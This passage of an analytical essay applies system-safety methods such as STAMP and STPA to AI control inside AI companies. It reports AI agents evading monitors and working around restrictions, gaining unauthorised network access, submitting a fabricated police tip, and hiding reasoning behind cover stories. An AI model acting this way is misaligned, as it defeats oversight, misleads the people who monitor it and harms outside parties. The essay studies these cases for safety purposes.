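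The best-known theorist of this approach is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), every system has safety constraints, which are limits it must stay within. An accident happens when the system's controllers fail to enforce them. For example, one constraint might be that no car enters a lane where people are working. The car's software, the road crew, the car company and the state regulator all help to enforce it.

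The controllers form a hierarchy. In the hospital, the urgency program influences which patients the nurses see first, and the nurses can overrule it. A manager controls the nurses' workload through the rota, the hospital's board controls the manager's budget, and a regulator sets rules for the board and the vendor. Instructions travel down the hierarchy and information has to travel back up. If the monthly count of false alarms goes to the vendor but never to the manager, the rota will stay wrong even though the program works as intended and the nurses and the manager do their jobs.

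*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The model may be software or a manager's idea of what happens in, for example, a waiting room. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because this model doesn't match the real process. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The officials could act on the system's output, but their model of the process left out what a false accusation would do to a family.

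In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the same model to the fear that people will lose control of AI. They note that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard, meaning a system state that can lead to a loss under bad conditions.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a component does what its specification says. Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Federal investigators found that the car's control system was not designed to identify crossing traffic of that kind. The software met its specification, but the specification left out a common event on the road. The investigators also criticised the design for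 letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

Parts can also meet their specifications and fail in combination. Suppose the hospital's program updates its list of urgent patients every 15 minutes, and a nurse checks the list just as often. A patient who arrives just after an update waits 15 minutes to appear on the list. If the nurse checked just before the patient appeared, the patient waits almost another 15 minutes, for a total of nearly half an hour. A hospital that needs to see urgent patients within 20 minutes will therefore sometimes fail, even though the program and the nurse both kept to their schedules. An alarm at each update would remove the second wait, but a more accurate program wouldn't help.

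A safe system can likewise include unreliable parts. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but airlines can use them and still fly safely because crews receive new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes.

Reliability still matters. A chatbot that invents fewer facts will mislead fewer people in most settings, and a monitor that often breaks down is of little use. But a test of one component can't establish that the system around it is safe, and improving that component may not reduce the main hazard.

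### Challenger and the 737 MAX

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses past disasters to argue that AI companies are repeating old organisational mistakes. AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless text.

One of their cases is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman explained the physical cause by showing how a rubber seal in the rocket would fail in the cold. But a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching at temperatures below the rocket's design range. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a "normalization of deviance" in the organisation, which had gradually accepted a degraded condition because it had not yet caused a visible disaster. The managers had feedback about the seals,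 but their model of the rocket had changed so that they no longer treated this feedback as a reason to stop.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how commercial incentives can weaken safety work. Boeing was under competitive pressure to update an old aircraft with new engines, and it added a subsystem that could push the nose down automatically. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around this change. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

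In both crashes a faulty sensor set off the subsystem, so one part did fail. But the software responded to the false reading as its designers had intended, and the pilots had to counteract a system they knew little about. The tanker evidence also illustrates what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap, since a good record in one aircraft didn't carry over to another.

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from these and other cases.

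| Lesson | A past case | What it looks like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Treating a good benchmark score as proof of safety |
| Incentives outweigh caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot block a release |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Selling test versions that customers come to depend on |
| Bad news doesn't travel | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on a product's harms |
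| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Leaving safety to filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility down | The Uber test car | Blaming the person "in the loop" |

An internal test showed that the bank's bonds would lose value if interest rates rose. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model instead of reducing the risk. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it.

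Part of the remedy is to give critics authority. Many organisations appoint someone to look for flaws in a plan, but experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information and real influence over the decision. It also helps if managers agree beforehand how they will respond to a warning, so that they don't have to argue about it when a launch is pending.

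Large technology companies already use organisational rules to keep their services running. Under a practice called site reliability engineering, managers set an "error budget" for each service. If the target is to be available 99.9% of the time, the budget for a 30-day month is 43 minutes of downtime. A team that has used up its 43 minutes has to delay new features and work on stability. Executives can usually override the rule, but the practice is designed to make that difficult.

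An AI company could set a similar error budget for harmful actions by its agents. However, an error budget allows some failure, which is reasonable for a slow website but not for a catastrophe. Companies also have a strong reason to keep to a budget for their own services, because they lose money when those services go down. They have less reason when the harm falls on outsiders, and Kroll and colleagues think that external pressure, such as regulation, has to make companies commit in those cases.

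The six lessons come from organisations that had disasters. Many others have worked in a permanent rush without one, so accidents alone can't show how much the rush raised the risk. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, the absence of accidents doesn't prove that a precaution works. Researchers also disagree about whether extra controls help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they make a complex system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. Leveson addresses this by deriving each control from a model of the whole system and, where possible, redesigning the system so that the hazard can't arise.

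Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a disaster caused by AI itself, because they think it draws attention away from harms in real settings. That position doesn't follow from system safety. Barrett and colleagues use Leveson's model to study loss of control, and they include risks to humanity's survival among the possible losses.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. A week later, Dobbe (2025) argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The report's glossary defined a system as AI models combined with components such as interfaces and filters, which left out the people who use them. It defined safety mainly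 as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argued that this definition describes reliability rather than safety, because whether an output does harm depends on what happens after the model produces it. The report did recommend system safety methods in its chapter on managing risk, but not in its executive summary.

Dobbe's strongest conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety requirements come from a particular use and a general-purpose model has none. Dobbe also cites what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit what a bridge builder can attempt, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do. In safety-critical settings, Dobbe would often prefer a simpler model built for the job.

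A hospital that adopts a general-purpose model has a particular use for it and can analyse that use. A simpler model is easier to analyse, but if it misses twice as many urgent patients, the hospital may be safer with the complicated one and a well-designed check. Dobbe's example of a highly accurate facial recognition system that can help a government persecute a minority is weaker than the others. That harm is deliberate, and an analysis meant to prevent accidents won't stop an organisation that wants the result.

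The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), responds to some of these points and moves away from others. It discusses institutional challenges alongside technical ones and has a section on society's resilience. It treats reliability as one source of risk, separate from loss of control. It also reports that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This supports Dobbe's view that tests of the model aren't enough.

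However, the new edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included. Bengio and colleagues leave these to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. This division is sensible for a document already well over a hundred pages long, but it makes interactions between the two groups of risks easier to miss. Dobbe was one of the edition's many informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with Dobbe on hazard analysis for AI, was one of its core writers.

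### Looking for hazards inside an AI company

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a standard procedure in system safety for finding hazards before an accident. It starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They chose this setting because such an agent may be able to change the company's infrastructure, including the tools for training and testing AI.

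Carlucci and colleagues imagined a company based on the published safety policies and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with laws and research on AI control. They assumed that automated monitors already watched the company's agents, that people reviewed code before it entered the shared codebase, and that at least some agents ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach. They then asked what could still go wrong with these sensible precautions in place.

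An STPA analysis begins with losses. Carlucci and colleagues listed six things the company could lose: its intellectual property, its adherence to its own ethical and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal compliance, and human control over its code and infrastructure. Because all six are losses to the company, harm to the public enters only indirectly, for example as a legal liability. Carlucci and colleagues chose this scope because they wanted to analyse a system that the company can control, and they regard society as a larger system with its own losses. But the rest of the analysis depends on which losses are listed, and residents near a power station would probably have listed a blackout first.

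Next come the hazards. Carlucci and colleagues identified eight:

1. The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
2. Its work enters the codebase without an effective independent check.
3. Automated tools alone decide which monitoring data a person sees.
4. The safeguards don't match what the model can do.
5. The agent receives a task beyond what the company has validated it for.
6. It works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.
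7. It influences the tests, monitors or training data that the company uses to judge it.
8. Other systems depend on it so heavily that nobody can shut it down safely.

Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For the sixth hazard, the constraint is that the overseers must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action in time. If they can't, a further constraint requires the company to slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

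The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who can act on what and who receives which information. In this case, the controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The agent acts on the codebase by writing code and running commands. The engineer instructs the agent, changes its permissions and can shut it down. The safety team can also shut it down, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent is therefore both a controller and part of a controlled process, like a ward manager in a hospital.

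For every command in this structure, the analysts ask when it would be an unsafe control action. There are four possibilities, which the safety team's power to shut down the agent illustrates:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The agent is producing harmful output and the team lets it run |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The team shuts down an agent that is working normally |
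| The timing is wrong | The team shuts the agent down after the harm is done |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, because a shutdown is a single command |

The second row is easy to overlook. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can leave the code broken, and if a team raises too many false alarms, colleagues may stop cooperating.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which describe how each error could happen. A shutdown could come late because the team knows about the problem but needs approval from people who are asleep, or because the alert is waiting in a queue or is one of hundreds. The shutdown may also work perfectly but come after an automated process has copied the agent's code to other systems. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and grouped them into 35 general types. Many involve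 no broken part, such as those caused by automation bias, by employees facing personal consequences for raising the alarm, or by controllers each assuming that someone else is watching.

### A stop command that arrives too late

OpenAI has described a monitoring system that covers about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, with human review following about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Carlucci and colleagues used this delay in their model. Suppose an agent in the imaginary company keeps working during that time and takes one action every ten seconds:

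30 minutes × 6 actions per minute = 180 actions

A 30-minute delay between the monitor's flag and the shutdown command would let an agent that acts every ten seconds take 180 further actions, even if the monitor flagged the right event, the reviewer made the right decision and the shutdown worked at once. Better detection wouldn't change this number, and an agent that acts every second would take 1,800 actions in the same time.

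The company could shorten the delay. If a review took one minute, the slower agent would take only six actions before it stopped. The company could also slow the agent down, but limiting it to ten actions in half an hour would mean allowing only one every three minutes. That would make the agent 18 times slower and remove much of the reason for using it.

A cheaper solution is to separate actions by whether anyone can undo them. If the agent makes 180 edits to a private copy of the code, a person can delete the copy, assuming the edits are reviewed before integration. If it runs 180 commands on live servers, some of the damage may be permanent. The company can let the edits proceed at full speed and check the commands before they run, as a safety filter does. Some AI companies already use such automatic blocks for their most autonomous agents. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the half-hour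 review is oversight, and the company needs control for anything it can't reverse.

This example shows what STPA adds to a test of the model. An evaluation might show that the agent behaves well in 9,999 of 10,000 sessions, but it would not measure how long the company takes to stop the remaining one.

### Who can reduce a deployment?

Carlucci and colleagues also examined whether the companies' published plans make sense as a control system. They used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method that engineers apply to a design while it is still a written description. They combined the public documents into one account of how a typical AI company says it operates, then checked each control loop for a controller, an action and a source of feedback.

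The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the documents. They describe technical safeguards such as monitoring and access controls in some detail, but give much less information about who manages them. For example, they name mechanisms that limit which commands an agent can run, but not who decides which commands to permit. Reviewers check individual code changes, but the documents don't assign anyone to notice when many small exceptions have added up to a large one. They also don't identify who carries out the company's assessment of catastrophic risk or who reports incidents to the regulator, although California law requires both the assessment and the reporting.

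The most striking gap is in who controls the size of a deployment. The documents name an official who can expand it by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues say that no one has matching authority to reduce it, but their own table lists an executive safety officer who can authorise or restrict the scope of deployment. The documents also state that the company can pause or restrict a model already in use when confidence in it falls, but they don't specify who would do this or what information would prompt them to act.

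A company may have assigned responsibilities that its public documents omit, and its staff may know exactly whom to call in an emergency, but outsiders can't check what hasn't been disclosed. Companies could fill many of these gaps by publishing a page of names and duties. The total of 50 counts a missing job title and a missing shutdown procedure equally, so it doesn't measure danger.

### Safeguards that weaken together

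A control system can have every necessary part and still get worse with use. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, concluded that organisations tend to move towards higher risk under pressure to cut costs, and that this movement is predictable enough to manage. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this movement using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a method for analysing how ordinary variation in work can combine into failure. They divided the company's work into six functions, such as writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, then traced how the functions depend on each other and identified four patterns.

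The broadest risk is correlated drift. The company's policies affect the engineer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor, so pressure to work faster can weaken all of them together. Staff add exceptions to the permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but the effects multiply. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, together they miss 0.1%. If each one's miss rate doubles to 20%, together they miss 0.8%, which is eight times as many. The increase will be larger still if the safeguards also start to miss the same problems.

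Another pattern appears suddenly, when the company replaces the model. The agent's abilities change, but the monitors still have settings that suited the old model. This is probably the easiest of the four patterns to prevent, because the company knows the date of the change and can retest the monitors first.

Over time, the agent's earlier work can become the standard for judging its later work. It writes code, tests and documentation, then uses them as a guide for later tasks. If it regularly overlooks a certain kind of error, its tests will overlook that error too. Reviewers who learn what normal code looks like from the same codebase may also stop noticing these errors.

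The last pattern affects even careful reviewers. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, not whether the code is a good idea. A company could hide the explanation until the reviewer has formed an opinion, much like the interfaces that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

### Twice the code and less review

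Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from the structure of the work and did not observe them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on drift from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed per month. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

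The company reached its target, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a rise of about 46% to AI use, though developers chose for themselves when and how much to use it. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

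Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares to counts for every 100 pull requests that the company used to produce.

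| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a person's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With automated review | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. This closely matches the first of the four patterns, in which the amount of work grows faster than the capacity to check it.

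The predicted decline in quality didn't appear. The share of pull requests that engineers later undid stayed flat, as did the share that needed fixes soon afterwards. One explanation is that the automated reviewers caught as much as the people they replaced. In that case the company had changed its safeguards without weakening them, and reducing human review would be a sensible way to save effort.

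The flat share of reverted pull requests is reassuring about ordinary faults. If a change breaks the product, customers will complain and someone will undo it, however little review it received. Reverts are a much poorer measure of faults that nobody notices, such as a security hole or an unnecessary permission. With about three times as many pull requests, a flat share also means about three times as many reverts. The study covers less than a year after the order, in a company that sells business software, so it can't show whether lighter review would let through a rare, serious error by an agent with access to an AI developer's own safeguards.

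Human comments have also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. Those with signs of AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to receive human review. But the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, including on pull requests with no sign of AI. Some of those pull requests probably involved AI that left no trace, but the fall may also have other causes.

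There is good evidence that code is now checked less thoroughly, but none yet that this has made the code worse. A company could test whether its own safeguards are weakening by planting known errors in a sample of pull requests, as airports do with fake images of weapons in baggage scans, and counting how many the reviewers and the automated tools each catch.

### What the methods leave out

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents. Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", which procedures describe, from "work as done", which is what people actually do. FRAM is meant to analyse work as done, so applying it properly would require access to a real company's reviewers and records. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents. This shows that outsiders with access can find weaknesses in a real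 control system, but it doesn't confirm the particular hazards that Carlucci and colleagues listed.

The results also depend on judgement. Another team might draw the system's boundary elsewhere, name different losses and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the methods make such choices visible so that others can check them. Their use of language models to suggest scenarios may also bias the results, because a model may keep proposing familiar kinds of failure. One way to estimate how much the results depend on the team would be to give several teams the same documents and see how many of the same hazards they find.

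None of the three methods gives probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues consider this honest, since there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate, and Leveson is sceptical of probabilistic risk estimates more generally. This is a fair objection to a precise figure for an unprecedented event, but a manager with eight hazards, 35 types of scenario and money for three improvements still has to rank them. Many of the relevant quantities can be measured, such as how long an alert waits, how many pull requests each reviewer handles and how many permission exceptions are more than a year old. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking such figures, and leave the ranking to the companies that have them.

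There is also little evidence on whether the methods prevent accidents in AI companies. STPA has a long record in other industries, and Carlucci and colleagues needed to adapt it very little. But finding plausible hazards on paper is easier than reducing harm, and no trial has compared companies that use STPA with companies that don't.

A more specific weakness of FRAM is its assumption that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that failures come from the way their efforts combine. The four patterns can occur without any agent having bad intentions, so they are worth correcting in any case. But an agent that works around restrictions, or learns which of its actions the monitors overlook, would violate the assumption. Its errors would be concentrated where the safeguards were weakest, rather than varying like those of a tired reviewer.

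## Whether institutions can contain highly capable AI

Researchers disagree about whether institutions could contain AI agents that became very good at getting around restrictions. Some expect institutions to limit even severe risks, because people decide which systems to build and how much access to give them. Others reply that institutional safeguards depend on monitors and reports that a capable agent could defeat.

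### The case for relying on institutions

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made one of the strongest claims for institutions, arguing that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, including future ones. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

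Lazar seems to have used "only" to mean that technical work is not enough, rather than that it is unnecessary. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), he told a Stanford meeting in November 2023 that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

At the same meeting, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a result from technical safety research to argue for including more people in AI development. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete measure of what someone wants will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off. It does this by taking resources from whatever the measure leaves out. Suppose a program divides 100 nursing hours between emergency patients and long-stay patients, but its score counts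 only emergency waiting times. Each hour the program moves to emergency patients raises the score, so it continues until the long-stay patients have no nurses.

The mathematics is the same if the measure leaves out a group of people instead of one person's wish. The excluded group then ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. However, the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent. If neglected long-stay patients end up in the emergency department, for example, waiting times rise and the program has a reason to leave them some nurses.

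A more radical criticism, which draws on Karl Marx and Langdon Winner, denies that anyone has lost control of AI. On this view, people tend to attribute a will to machines they don't understand, as they did with steam engines and home computers. Rapid change then seems to happen by itself, although particular companies and governments chose its direction and speed. These critics say that a powerful minority already controls AI, so alignment is a political problem. They want the public to have a say over technology, including the power to refuse it. In 2022, for example, protesters in San Francisco stopped the police from deploying armed robots.

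The critics are right that companies choose how fast to develop AI, but choosing to build a machine doesn't guarantee control over what it does. Wiener's factory owner freely chose to automate and still learned too late that production should have stopped. This also weakens Kroll and colleagues' rejection of the idea that AI itself could cause disasters, because an agent can do something nobody ordered without having a will of its own.

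In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. On their view, a company wouldn't put an AI in charge of a factory before it had proved reliable at smaller jobs. The main defences against misalignment would therefore lie outside the model, and many of them, such as limited permissions and monitoring, are already familiar. This view is partly testable, because it implies that AI will gain access to important systems only after it has proved reliable.

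### When an agent works around its safeguards

The opposing argument starts from the premise that safeguards depend on each other. Suppose there are ten kinds of harmful action and a company's monitor detects nine of them. A reviewer reads the monitor's alerts, a safety committee reads the reviewer's monthly report, and a regulator reads the committee's. The monitor detects 90% of an agent's harmful actions if they are spread evenly across the ten kinds, but none if the agent has learned in training to use only the kind the monitor misses. The reviewer then receives no alerts and reports no incidents to the committee, so the regulator sees a company with an excellent record.

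Another committee wouldn't help, because it would read the same empty report. Most institutional safeguards share FRAM's assumption that failures come from people and machines doing their best. Baum showed that training can reward violations that a monitor misses, so an AI can break this assumption without malice.

But the argument applies only to layers that depend on information the agent can influence. An electricity meter shows how much power a data centre used, and a bank keeps its record of a payment even if the agent deletes its own copy. An institution can therefore recover some control by adding a layer with its own source of information. This is harder when the agent writes code, because much of the evidence about its work is also code.

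Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, tested how well agents respond to restrictions. They distinguish alignment, which shapes what a system usually does, from controllability, meaning whether authorised people can stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it runs. A well-aligned agent might behave properly in nearly every conversation and still carry on after a stop command.

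Their test, ControlBench, has 900 tasks in six categories, such as exploring a company's internal systems or tampering with software that other programs rely on. Each task includes a goal, a safety condition and a behaviour that the agent should not complete. The agent fails if it proceeds with that behaviour, for example by trying to use a prohibited tool or by giving someone enough detail to finish the job. Li and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an agent program, with the model GPT-5.2, both alone and with two kinds of safeguard built from "skills" that extend what the program does.

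| Share of tasks failed | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Exploring internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The better of the two safeguards prevented about 45 failures out of 567. In many of the remaining cases, the agent acknowledged the restriction, then looked for another way to reach the same goal or completed useful parts of it. Its cautious replies alone would have made the safeguards look more effective than they were.

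The added skills restrained this agent poorly, but these results don't show that nobody could have stopped it. Li and colleagues did not test cruder measures such as cancelling the agent's passwords or disconnecting its server. They also wrote many of the tasks using techniques for tricking models into harmful behaviour, so in some failures the agent obeyed a bad request rather than resisting a stop command. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a leading model.

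Li and colleagues propose a control layer that would check every use of a tool, remember earlier restrictions and stop the agent when necessary. They present it as a design goal and have not built it. They argue that the layer matters most when alignment is imperfect or uncertain, anticipating the objection that better alignment will make it unnecessary. They also acknowledge that it could block useful work, and that someone has to decide who may interrupt an agent. An institution has to make that decision, so even a technical solution would depend partly on a well-run organisation.

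### Break-ins during security tests

Several events in 2026 provide evidence from real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they also ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have. Many security tests involve breaking into systems, so the organisations' mistake was to let the exercise reach real targets.

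Anthropic also had trouble finding out what had happened. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while gathering material for the outside evaluators at METR, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

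Outside scrutiny helped here, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to share them. The larger search is reassuring too, though Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and may have overlooked the same things they did. Anthropic could check for this by having people, or another company's model, read a random sample.

The break-ins are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view because the models got access to the open internet by mistake, without anyone deciding that they were reliable enough for it. Gradual adoption protects against hasty decisions, but less well against errors in setting up a test. The remedy is still quite ordinary, since engineers can try to reach an outside website from the test environment before they put a model in it.

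### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
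- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

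The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions had banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

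The gap in the instructions explains why the model could use the form, but not why it made up a witness statement. A person with the same list of banned actions would know not to do that. Anthropic's own failures were separate. It let a model act on random live websites with an incomplete list of prohibitions, and the tip was not reported to the police until 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It was far longer than the half-hour review in Carlucci and colleagues' imaginary company.

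The tip did little damage because the website's ordinary spam filter caught it and it was never forwarded to the police. This supports the view that existing institutions can absorb some of AI's mistakes, but the tip was a single vague message. If agents sent 10,000 tips and the filter caught 99% of them, detectives would still have 100 false leads to read.

The link-shortening cases better support the other side. The limits on the fetching tool were a safeguard, and Claude found a route they didn't cover. Developers noticed and little harm resulted, so the cases show that models already work around restrictions, but not that they can defeat a whole organisation.

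Anthropic responded with changes of both kinds. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). If staff set this up correctly, it works however a model is inclined to behave, but it is suitable only for tests, because an agent that books flights for customers, for example, needs the web. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026), Anthropic also thinks that some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automatic classifiers.

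One of these classifiers resembles the safety filters that control engineers recommend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests that ran inside its sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems. Models did exploit several misconfigurations, but without compromising anything outside. This suggests that isolation has worked when people set it up properly, and that much of the remaining risk comes from misconfiguration.

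### Employees' doubts about internal models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, or even impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

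If that is common, it supports the argument about dependent layers, because reviewers who read a false account of the model's reasoning would pass it on to everyone above them. Google's accidental experiment, in which a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, also makes this plausible. However, Mills's sources are unnamed and Axios did not publish the test results. The article shows serious concern inside the companies, but not how many employees share it or how often the models evaded control.

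Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unlike a customer's chatbot, an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the code for its own monitors. Fewer outsiders would also be able to study the model.

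Some of Mills's sources want companies to stop training new models entirely. A company could do this without solving any technical problem, so the political critics are right that people still have a choice. But a company that stops can't make its competitors stop, so no company controls the race between them. Critics who say that a minority is in control tend to overlook this.

### Why partial alignment could be dangerous

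The AI researcher David Krueger argues that this competition could make partial success at alignment dangerous, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to be very profitable before it is trustworthy. Companies then deploy it widely because they collect the profits while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe.

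The argument depends on how quickly use grows compared with how quickly failures become rarer. Suppose an agent goes through three stages:

| Stage | Failure rate | Tasks per day | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Useful but not trustworthy | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Highly reliable | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 |

Between the first two stages, the agent becomes 100 times less likely to fail at each task, but its use grows 10,000 times, so total failures rise 100 times. In the third stage, reliability improves much faster than use grows, and the danger falls. The rise in failures isn't inevitable. A company could limit the second agent to 10,000 tasks a day and have only 10 failures a day, but it would give up 99% of the agent's business.

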